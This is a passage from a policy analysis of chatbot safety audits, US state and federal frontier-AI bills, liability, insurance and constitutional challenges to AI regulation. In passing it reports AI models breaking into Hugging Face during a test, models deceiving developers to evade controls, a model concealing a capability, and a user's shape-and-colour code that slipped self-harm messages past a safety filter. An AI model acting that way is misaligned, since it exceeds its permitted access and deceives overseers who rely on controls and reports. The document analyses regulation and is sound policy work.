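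Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 real conversations with the chatbot Ash, using an AI judge to look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge flagged 800. Ash's separate safety filter had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed 80 cases that the filter had missed. The chatbot itself had given crisis information in 77 of those cases, but not in the other three, which involved self-harm. Clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random. They found such content in six and no failures to provide crisis information, and concluded that such failures occur in at most about 0.5% of all conversations.

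The audit also found a failure that a test designer would probably not have thought of. One user had agreed a code with Ash in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and levels of danger, and the filter missed later messages that used only the code. The audit measured whether a crisis line appeared in the conversation, but nobody followed up with the users to find out what they did next.

Press reports can include what eventually happened to a chatbot user, but they don't count the users who came to no harm. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found at least three cases of suicide or attempted suicide in which relatives or clinicians believed that a chatbot had contributed. At a rate of 14 per 100,000, about 1,400 of every ten million people would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them will have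 used one recently. Case reports can show how a chatbot can go wrong, because investigators can read the transcript, but they can't show whether chatbots increase the number of suicides.

Long-term studies have a different weakness because people usually choose whether to keep using a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. This doesn't prove that the companionship was the cause, because people already withdrawing from others may be the most likely to stay with a companion.

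Researchers still need a way to link chatbot conversations to users' health. Users could donate their transcripts and let researchers connect them to hospital and death records, much as some patients do for medical research. Drug regulators rely on doctors to report suspected side effects, but few doctors ask about chatbots, so adding a question about chatbot use to the emergency-room forms completed after a suicide attempt would help at little cost.

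Companies could also test updates by giving two versions that have passed the tests to random halves of their users for three months, then comparing how often people in each group show signs of crisis. A study of deaths would need three million people per group. A popular chatbot has enough users for that, but few versions stay in use for a full year. Suicide attempts are far more common than deaths, so hospital records of attempts would give an answer sooner. Users should know that the company runs such comparisons, and an outside board should be able to stop one, because the company has a reason not to scrutinize a version that keeps people talking.

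## What have legislatures passed or drafted instead?

American legislators have been most willing to require disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None of these laws requires a kill switch or drug-style testing of chatbots, and none creates criminal liability for executives.

### Three state laws

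California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect their model weights. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, a company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

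New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred companies from releasing models that pose certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which no other state law does, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

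The penalties are small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and the caps in the three states range from $1 million to $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Anthropic takes in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. The fines are mainly for failing to publish, failing to report or breaking the company's own framework, so a developer that sets itself a lenient limit and stays within it complies even if its model is dangerous.

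Legislators chose this approach partly because of what happened to SB 1047, the shutdown bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment notes that later bills dropped SB 1047's most controversial provisions, including liability for developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks. The largest developers were already publishing them voluntarily, which helps explain the consensus.

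The gaps in California's law matter more than its fines. Its threshold of 10^26 operations would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, based on Kaplan's disclosure. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but its duties under the law would apply only to that model.

The other gap is in the definition of an incident. The state laws generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, but they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so California could probably have demanded a report only by showing that the models had deceived OpenAI, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely.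 Despite its faults, the AI Kill Switch Act's definition better covers warning signs that come before any harm.

California may soon go further. On 7 December 2026, legislators there introduced a package that includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, safety standards and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). thezvi endorsed one of the bills, AB 1, as bringing SB 53 "closer to what it should have been". Another, SB 27, would limit how much computing power developers devote to AI research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. A shutdown plan is weaker than the ability to shut a system down. A company can write a convincing plan without testing whether it works, so the legislation would also need to require drills.

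### Who could block a model?

Debate in Congress has shifted from disclosure requirements to government control of advanced AI models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act as they stood on 4 December. All three proposals would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much the government would have to prove before blocking a model.

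Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, defined using the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion as in California, according to PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*. The power would cover models still in development, so it could apply to an internal prototype like OpenAI's.

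The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, but its higher tiers depend on how much a company and its affiliates spent on AI development over the previous 36 months (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A well-funded laboratory with no revenue could therefore face the full duties, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act's revenue test would exempt it. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. The new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

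The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, comes closest to drug approval, because a company could not release an advanced model until the regulator had approved it. Independent organisations would test the models. Hashim and colleagues observe that requiring approval would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. A separate emergency power would apply when a model poses what Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate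 danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Anthropic's draft would give the government the least power. Politico obtained it in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its test. To block a model, the government would have to prove to a court that there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured. It would also have to prove that the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

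| Proposal | Who could block a model | What the government must show | Does state law survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk (July text) | Stronger state laws do, since the revision |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator, by withholding approval | Nothing at first, because release needs approval | Stronger state laws do |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | An unacceptable danger, or a serious and immediate one for an emergency order | Stronger state laws do |
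| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk from one of three listed causes | Some would not, though Anthropic is rewriting this part |

Suppose tests show that an unreleased model could guide an amateur through most of the steps of making a biological weapon. Suppose also that experts see a 2% chance of somebody succeeding with its help in the next year, and expect 10,000 deaths if that happens. The expected death toll is then 200, four times the 50 in the definition of a catastrophe.

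Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval until the company fixed the problem. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary could refuse approval if the model failed a published standard. Under July's FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to argue that a 2% risk spread over a year is "imminent", which strains the word. Anthropic's draft would require a judge to agree. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary no power to act, because no incident has occurred. A statute could avoid the problem by basing the test on how likely and how severe the harm is, and requiring imminence only for orders that take effect before a hearing.

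Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says the company's draft would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. He is right if the draft's procedure would replace improvised tools such as June's export controls, which required no proof. But those controls may have been prompted by a false alarm, and a court hearing is a reasonable protection against that. Judges can rule within hours when they have to. The draft's imminence test is a worse feature than its requirement for a court hearing.

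### Who would do the evaluating?

Anthropic's draft relies on evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and must report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their work. The laboratories may pay them, provided the fee does not depend on the results. That rule would probably not have stopped the false reports from Gujarat's pollution auditors, because an auditor who reports bad news can expect to lose the client even if the fee is unconditional. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund worked in Gujarat, and would suit these evaluators too.

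Government evaluators would avoid the conflict of interest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a blueprint for federal rules, suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent, given that there are only about five frontier laboratories. If each released six models a year, the government would have 30 to evaluate, which is manageable, unlike certifying every business's chatbot. The institute also warns that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's staff and tools. A staff shortage would delay releases under the MONITOR Act, but would let dangerous models through under a bill that allows companies to release a model unless the government objects.

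A coalition that includes the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September asking for mandatory independent audits and standards that the government sets and enforces. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the coalition acknowledges that companies have made progress through voluntary agreements but says transparency is not enough without binding rules. The SAFE AI Act meets the coalition's criteria, but the revised FRONTIER Act does not.

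The SAFE AI Act's weakness is its slow timetable. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, companies would not face most of its requirements until September 2028. The White House is moving faster. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. The MONITOR Act lapses in early January unless Congress passes it within a month of its introduction, so for now these bills matter most as starting points for the next Congress.

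All three federal proposals include some form of off-switch and pre-release testing. But the testing covers catastrophic dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, so a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide could pass.

### How preemption shrank

Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the override could displace all three state laws for frontier developers.

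The draft was tougher than those laws in some ways. It allowed fines of $1 million per violation per day and counted some safety incidents in which nobody had been harmed. Its definition of catastrophic risk did not require the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because its preemption was so broad.

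His verdict depends on what states would otherwise have done. A three-year freeze does little harm if state laws are going to stay as mild as SB 53, but much more if they are about to become stricter, as California's December package suggests.

The sponsors narrowed the clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Federal law would override state rules on third-party audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. States would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. These limits persuaded the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, to endorse the bill, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. The narrower clause would also have spared a state law based on the Future of Life Institute's chatbot-testing bill.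 But the three state frontier laws consist mostly of rules on audits, incident reports and disclosures, so the narrower clause could still override the same kind of law as the broad one.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would again preempt state AI laws, while creating a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Anthropic's draft would also have displaced some state laws. After safety advocates objected, the company conceded that its wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

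By December, none of the three main proposals overrode stronger state laws. Jacobs describes hers as "a floor – not a ceiling". If Congress gave companies 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Companies would then have to meet several deadlines for the same event, a real but modest burden, since a report that satisfies the strictest state will usually satisfy the others. Conflicting safety standards would be a greater burden. If one state required a model to refuse all questions about a virus and another penalised unhelpful refusals to doctors, the developer might have to run two versions. Congress could reasonably override state law in such a conflict while leaving state reporting deadlines in place.

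### Lawsuits instead of prison

Civil liability is the main alternative to the declaration's criminal penalties, and the Future of Life Institute supports both. Its ARCH Act would impose strict liability for AI catastrophes. Victims would have to prove that the system caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. American courts already apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. It suits AI because the industry has few agreed standards of care. In the worked example, a jury would not have to decide whether releasing a chatbot with a 2% failure rate was careless.

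The institute's product-liability bill treats frontier models as products. In many states, someone who claims a product's design was defective must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. The two-week fix that the executive turned down would be strong evidence of this. The family would need to prove only that the fix was feasible, not that she knew about it.

Causation is also easier to prove in a civil case. Under the formula used earlier, a plaintiff would meet the civil standard of "more likely than not" by showing that harmful replies more than doubled the risk of death, while a prosecutor might need to show a twentyfold increase. Courts usually want evidence about the particular victim as well.

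The People-First Chatbot model bill and New Jersey's A5607 also rely on civil liability. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That closely matches the Hugging Face break-in, since OpenAI did not intend the attack and Hugging Face had no part in the test. The act is poorly suited to chatbot deaths, because a teenager who confides in a chatbot is its user and probably not a third party.

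Some of this is possible without new statutes. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI under existing Florida law after her son's death, and in January 2026 the company agreed to settle. A statute would mainly spare later families from having to establish that a chatbot is a product.

### A shield for developers

Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI backed, would instead protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in property damage. The developer would lose this protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or had not published its safety and transparency reports.

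There is a case for some protection, because a developer cannot foresee everything criminals will do with a general-purpose model, and unlimited liability for their crimes might keep useful models off the market. A conditional shield also gives companies a reason to publish. But Illinois has since made publication compulsory through SB 315, so the shield would reward large developers for something they must do anyway.

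The bill's threshold also means that a company whose carelessness killed 99 people could owe their families damages, while one whose carelessness killed 100 would owe nothing. The shield would remove the incentive to take care where the harm is greatest. If legislators want to limit what developers owe, a cap on total damages would be better, because the company would still pay up to the cap.

### What damages and insurance can do

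Imprisoning an executive does not pay the victims' medical bills. Stewart Parnell was sentenced to 28 years in prison after his company's peanut products made people ill. The company, the Peanut Corporation of America, went bankrupt within weeks of the outbreak, and the victims shared about $12 million from its insurer.

The Fukushima disaster is a larger example. Japanese law made the plant's owner, Tepco, strictly liable without limit, and the company has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation. Prosecutors declined to charge its executives, but a citizens' panel forced a trial. The court acquitted all three defendants in 2019, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the two who were still alive. Civil law secured compensation even though no executive was convicted, but Tepco could pay only because the state lent it the money and took control of the company.

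Insurance can also prevent harm. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured and refused to cover dangerous ones. An AI insurer could similarly charge less to a company that runs shutdown drills or fixes the failures its testers find. This works only if the insurer can tell a safe company from a dangerous one. Otherwise it will charge both the same, and the insured companies may become less careful because the insurer pays for the harm. Insurers have little data on AI catastrophes to set prices with, and some have sought to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, less than a third of the $1 billion that the statutes use to define a catastrophe.

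### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability stops working well when the damage exceeds what the company could pay. A company's expected bill for a risky release is

expected bill = p × min(H, A),

where p is the probability of the disaster, H is the harm and A is the most the company and its insurers could pay. Losses above A fall on the victims or taxpayers, so the company has no financial reason to prevent them.

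Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and a $1 billion precaution would halve that chance. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it prevents 0.5% × $500 billion = $2.5 billion of expected harm. Whether it is worthwhile for the company depends on A.

| Most that the company and its insurers could pay | What the precaution saves them | Worth $1 billion to them? |
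|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0.1 billion | No |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| $200 billion | $1 billion | Break-even |
| $500 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |

Compulsory insurance moves the company down the table, but not as far as the break-even point. American law requires the owner of each large nuclear reactor to buy $500 million of cover, and makes all the owners contribute if an accident costs more. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give each laboratory a reason to care about its competitors' safety. But with only about five frontier laboratories, each would have to promise $40 billion to reach the break-even point.

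The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages when a company's carelessness causes a limited accident but could have caused a catastrophe. These damages, which go beyond the victims' losses, would account for the risk of harm too large for the company to pay for. In the example, with $20 billion available, the unpaid part of the expected harm is 1% × $480 billion = $4.8 billion. If the same carelessness had a 50% chance of causing a smaller accident first, punitive damages of $9.6 billion after that accident would make the company face the whole expected cost. The company could afford this, and the $1 billion precaution would become worthwhile.

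Weil's method has two weaknesses. Experts would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened, and the two sides' estimates could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. American courts also rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the victims' losses. If the smaller accident did $100 million of damage, punitive damages of $9.6 billion would be 96 times the losses.

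Prison has one advantage over lawsuits, because an executive has the same number of years to lose whether the company is worth $20 billion or nothing. A narrow crime, such as defying a shutdown order, therefore makes the most sense for disasters too large for anyone to pay for, while lawsuits make the most sense for injuries and deaths that a solvent company can compensate. Neither threat is enough for the very worst disasters, because the harm cannot be undone and there may be no functioning court to hear the case. Only a power to stop the model beforehand would help, and Anthropic's draft and July's FRONTIER Act would let the government use it only once the danger was imminent.

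## Would the courts uphold these laws?

A federal judge could block any of these laws before it is enforced. American courts can strike down a statute that conflicts with the Constitution, and technology companies often sue before a new law takes effect. The main objections are likely to be that chatbot testing violates free speech, that the kill switch denies companies due process, and that the criminal offences are too vague. State laws could also be challenged for regulating business in other states or for conflicting with a federal law that protects online services from liability.

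### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Under the First Amendment, courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and most laws fail this test. If a chatbot's replies are not speech, the government needs only a reasonable basis for regulating them.

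The best-known ruling came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's death. Her claims included product liability, wrongful death and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). Character.AI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the claims on free-speech grounds. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused, saying she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", as Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights* reports. A company can't automatically appeal such a refusal, and the parties settled in January 2026. Her ruling does not bind other courts.

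Garcia's lawyers argued that words are speech only if a person means to express something by them. They cited a 1983 case about Blackie, a cat whose owners collected money from passers-by who wanted to hear him talk. The judges joked that Blackie was not a "person" with free-speech rights and could in any case speak for himself, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

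The argument leaves out the rights of the people who read the replies. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive political mail from foreign governments, whether or not those governments had any rights of their own. Conway accepted that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The free-speech group FIRE warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that leaving the output unprotected would give the government almost unlimited power over what AI may say. A critic quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gave the example of a law that barred chatbots from recognising more than two genders. Higher courts will probably give chatbot output at least some protection, since a state could otherwise ban chatbots from criticising its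 governor, so legislators should draft their laws on that assumption.

Free speech protections do not cover asking someone to commit a crime. Urging someone to commit suicide is a harder case because suicide is generally not a crime. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court reviewed the conviction of William Melchert-Dinkel, who had posed online as a suicidal young nurse and urged people to kill themselves. The court struck down the state's ban on "advising" or "encouraging" suicide but upheld its ban on assisting suicide. The GUARD Act's current wording, which covers a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces minors", is therefore more likely to be upheld than Senator Hawley's original text, which also covered encouraging adults.

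### Rules on content and rules on design

Judges are usually more lenient towards rules about how a product works than towards rules about the content it produces. In the Character.AI case, Judge Conway treated the app as a product only for claims about its defects, not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Her decision was narrower than the headline of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* suggests.

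Children's online safety laws have a poor record in court. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California cited studies that found a correlation between the games and aggression, but the Court wanted evidence that the games caused the aggression. Chatbot tests have a similar weakness, because most measure replies rather than harm to people.

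Another California law required online services to report on whether children might see harmful material and to plan how to reduce the risk. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit appeals court found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies judge other people's speech on the state's behalf. The risk assessments in the SAFE KIDS Act and Adam's Law look similar but are easier to defend, because a chatbot company would be assessing its own product. However, a requirement to assess "harmful content" in general would be open to the same challenge.

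Two rulings in 2025 were more favourable to regulators. The Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check users' ages, using a less demanding test than strict scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit mostly refused to block California's limits on "addictive" social media feeds for minors. Committee staff told Axios they wrote the CHATBOT Act to survive a First Amendment challenge, which probably explains why it relies heavily on parental controls.

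| Rule for chatbots | Free-speech risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No rewards at unpredictable intervals (Colorado's HB 1263) | Low | Regulates a feature, whatever the chatbot says |
| No claiming to be a licensed therapist (CHATBOT Act) | Low | Targets a false statement about a service |
| Tell minors that they are talking to AI (California's SB 243) | Fairly low | Requires a short, factual notice |
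| No soliciting a minor's suicide (GUARD Act) | Moderate | Depends on the words, but is narrow and protects children |
| Prevent emotional or developmental harm (FLI's model bill) | High | Could cover almost any difficult subject |

Some rules are hard to classify. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on optimising chatbots to agree with minors regulates a training method, but an evaluator would have to check compliance by reading what the chatbot says. The state would have a better case if it banned using minors' approval ratings as a training reward, because an auditor could check that in the company's records.

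### Approval before release

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop speech before anyone can hear it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required cinemas to get a censor's permission before showing a film. The Court said a censorship board must prove that a film is unprotected, decide within a short fixed time, and get a quick ruling from a judge. The justices pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books that promised a trial within one day of the two sides' filings and a decision within two days after the trial.

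FLI's model bill would fail all three requirements because it makes the company prove that its chatbot is safe, sets no deadline for the evaluator, and gives the company no right of appeal. Drug approval doesn't face this objection because drugs aren't speech.

Supporters of the bill could argue that *Freedman* doesn't apply because the tests concern safety, not ideas. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed a permit system for large park events with fewer safeguards than *Freedman* requires, because officials did not consider what anyone planned to say there. The system needed only clear standards and access to a court. A certificate for data protection or parental controls would probably qualify for the same exception. A test of how a chatbot answers a suicidal teenager is harder to fit, because the evaluator judges what the chatbot says.

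The SAFE KIDS Act and Adam's Law mostly avoid the problem by letting companies release a chatbot before an outside audit. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, but it addresses dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, where the government's interest is strongest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful negotiation.

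Developers of open-weight models could also challenge a law requiring a licence to publish model weights as a prior restraint on speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel accepted that argument against a licence requirement for exporting encryption source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules. The argument is weaker for model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read.

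### Shutting a model down before the hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process of law, and companies count as persons. Due process normally means notice and a chance to respond before the loss. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could contest an emergency order only after it was issued.

Courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of further safeguards, and the government's need to act quickly. They have often allowed emergency action. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize and destroy food that inspectors considered rotten, leaving the owner to sue afterwards. In 1974 it let officials seize a yacht without warning, because the owner could have sailed it away.

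The closest precedent is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), which upheld a law that lets federal inspectors close a mine immediately if they find an imminent danger to the public or a risk of serious environmental harm. The government must answer a request for temporary relief within five days. Lieu and Moran's bill also gives the Secretary five days to answer a company, but the Secretary only has to find that an incident "has occurred", even if nobody was hurt and the danger has passed. A court would probably accept an immediate order against a model that was still attacking hospitals, but might not accept one issued because a model had concealed a capability three weeks earlier.

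A recent case suggests that the government would have to explain the urgency. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a maker of sensors for self-driving cars, on a public list of Chinese military companies without first showing it the evidence. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), decided on 18 August, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it before the decision became final. The Pentagon could have delayed these steps only by showing a specific need for delay, and a general appeal to national security was not enough. The court also refused to assume that a hearing would have made no difference.

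### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those bans too. When it refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage government systems.

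Hegseth used two statutes, so two courts heard the dispute. A trial judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). An appeals panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

| Issue | California court | D.C. Circuit |
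|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk under the statute? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| When did Anthropic need a hearing? | Beforehand, since the Pentagon had shown no urgency | Afterwards was enough, with prompt notice |

The different wording of the two statutes explains the first row but not the second, where the judges drew opposite conclusions from much the same events. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years and had still won a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon acted only when negotiations failed, according to the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The California judge noted that the Pentagon had accepted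 the same restrictions for two years and threatened the designation only after the dispute became public. She also quoted the Pentagon's own memo, in which it complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memo makes her reading of the Pentagon's motive more convincing.

The rulings on timing matter most for a kill switch, because the AI Kill Switch Act would send challenges to the D.C. Circuit. The statute in the September case lets the Pentagon delay notice for an urgent national-security reason, while the one in *Hesai* did not mention notice. Congress could therefore improve the Act's chances by adding a similar emergency exception. That might not be enough, since the California court observed that following a statute doesn't excuse the government from its constitutional duties.

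The California case also shows why hearings are useful. The Pentagon assumed in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic can't do either to a deployed model, and the government later dropped the claim. An exchange of letters could have corrected the mistake. The same may be true of June's order against Fable 5, which was possibly a false alarm.

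The Pentagon's victory in September would be of limited help in defending a shutdown order. Even the California judge agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, but a shutdown order would stop a company from selling to everyone else, and courts give the government less freedom as a regulator than as a customer. A company that had criticised the administration could also claim retaliation, so officials would need evidence of an incident that would have justified the same order against any developer.

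A company may win in court too late for it to matter. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic during the case, although it called some of the company's questions "novel and difficult", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges described the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Even on an expedited timetable, the case took 200 days from filing to judgment, by which time a model could be obsolete.

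On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the panel gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending in late November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

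### How precise must a crime be?

A law is void for vagueness if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets officials decide case by case whom to punish. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained that it tolerates more vagueness in civil laws because the penalties are milder, and that businesses can often ask a regulator what a rule means. The Court demands more precision when a law threatens speech. A law that requires proof of knowledge or intent is easier to defend against a vagueness challenge.

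The same phrase can therefore be acceptable in one law and void in another. An agency could probably order companies to publish plans for preventing "catastrophic harm" and explain the term in guidance, but a law that made causing such harm a crime would need to include a numerical threshold.

Offences based on risk need careful drafting. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that gave longer sentences to people with earlier convictions for crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was. The Court did not object to laws that require a jury to assess how risky a defendant's actual conduct was. An offence of knowingly releasing a model that creates a serious risk of mass death could therefore survive, as long as the jury considers the particular model and what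 the executive knew about it.

Tennessee's SB 1493 is probably the criminal proposal most vulnerable in court, because it restricts speech and because nobody could say where ordinary politeness ends and the "emotional support" it forbids begins. An offence of disobeying a written shutdown order would be much safer from a vagueness challenge.

### One state and a national product

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not favour its own businesses or impose burdens on interstate trade that clearly outweigh the local benefits. AI companies argue that a strict law in one large state effectively sets the rules for the whole country.

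The argument that a state cannot pass laws that affect business in other states became weaker in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states produced nearly all the pork Californians ate. The Supreme Court upheld the law because it treated farmers in every state alike. By the same reasoning, a state could probably require tests for chatbots offered to its residents, even if companies found it cheaper to change the product everywhere.

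A state kill switch is more vulnerable. If California ordered a developer to stop every copy of a model, it would be controlling, for example, a service that a Texas company provides to an Ohio hospital. Florida's attorney general has proposed suspending only a company's activity in Florida, which is easier to defend. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, partly on interstate-commerce grounds.

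### Does Section 230 protect AI output?

Under Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act, an online service does not count as the publisher of information that somebody else provides. This is why people usually can't sue a social network over a user's post. The service loses this protection if it helped create the information, even in part.

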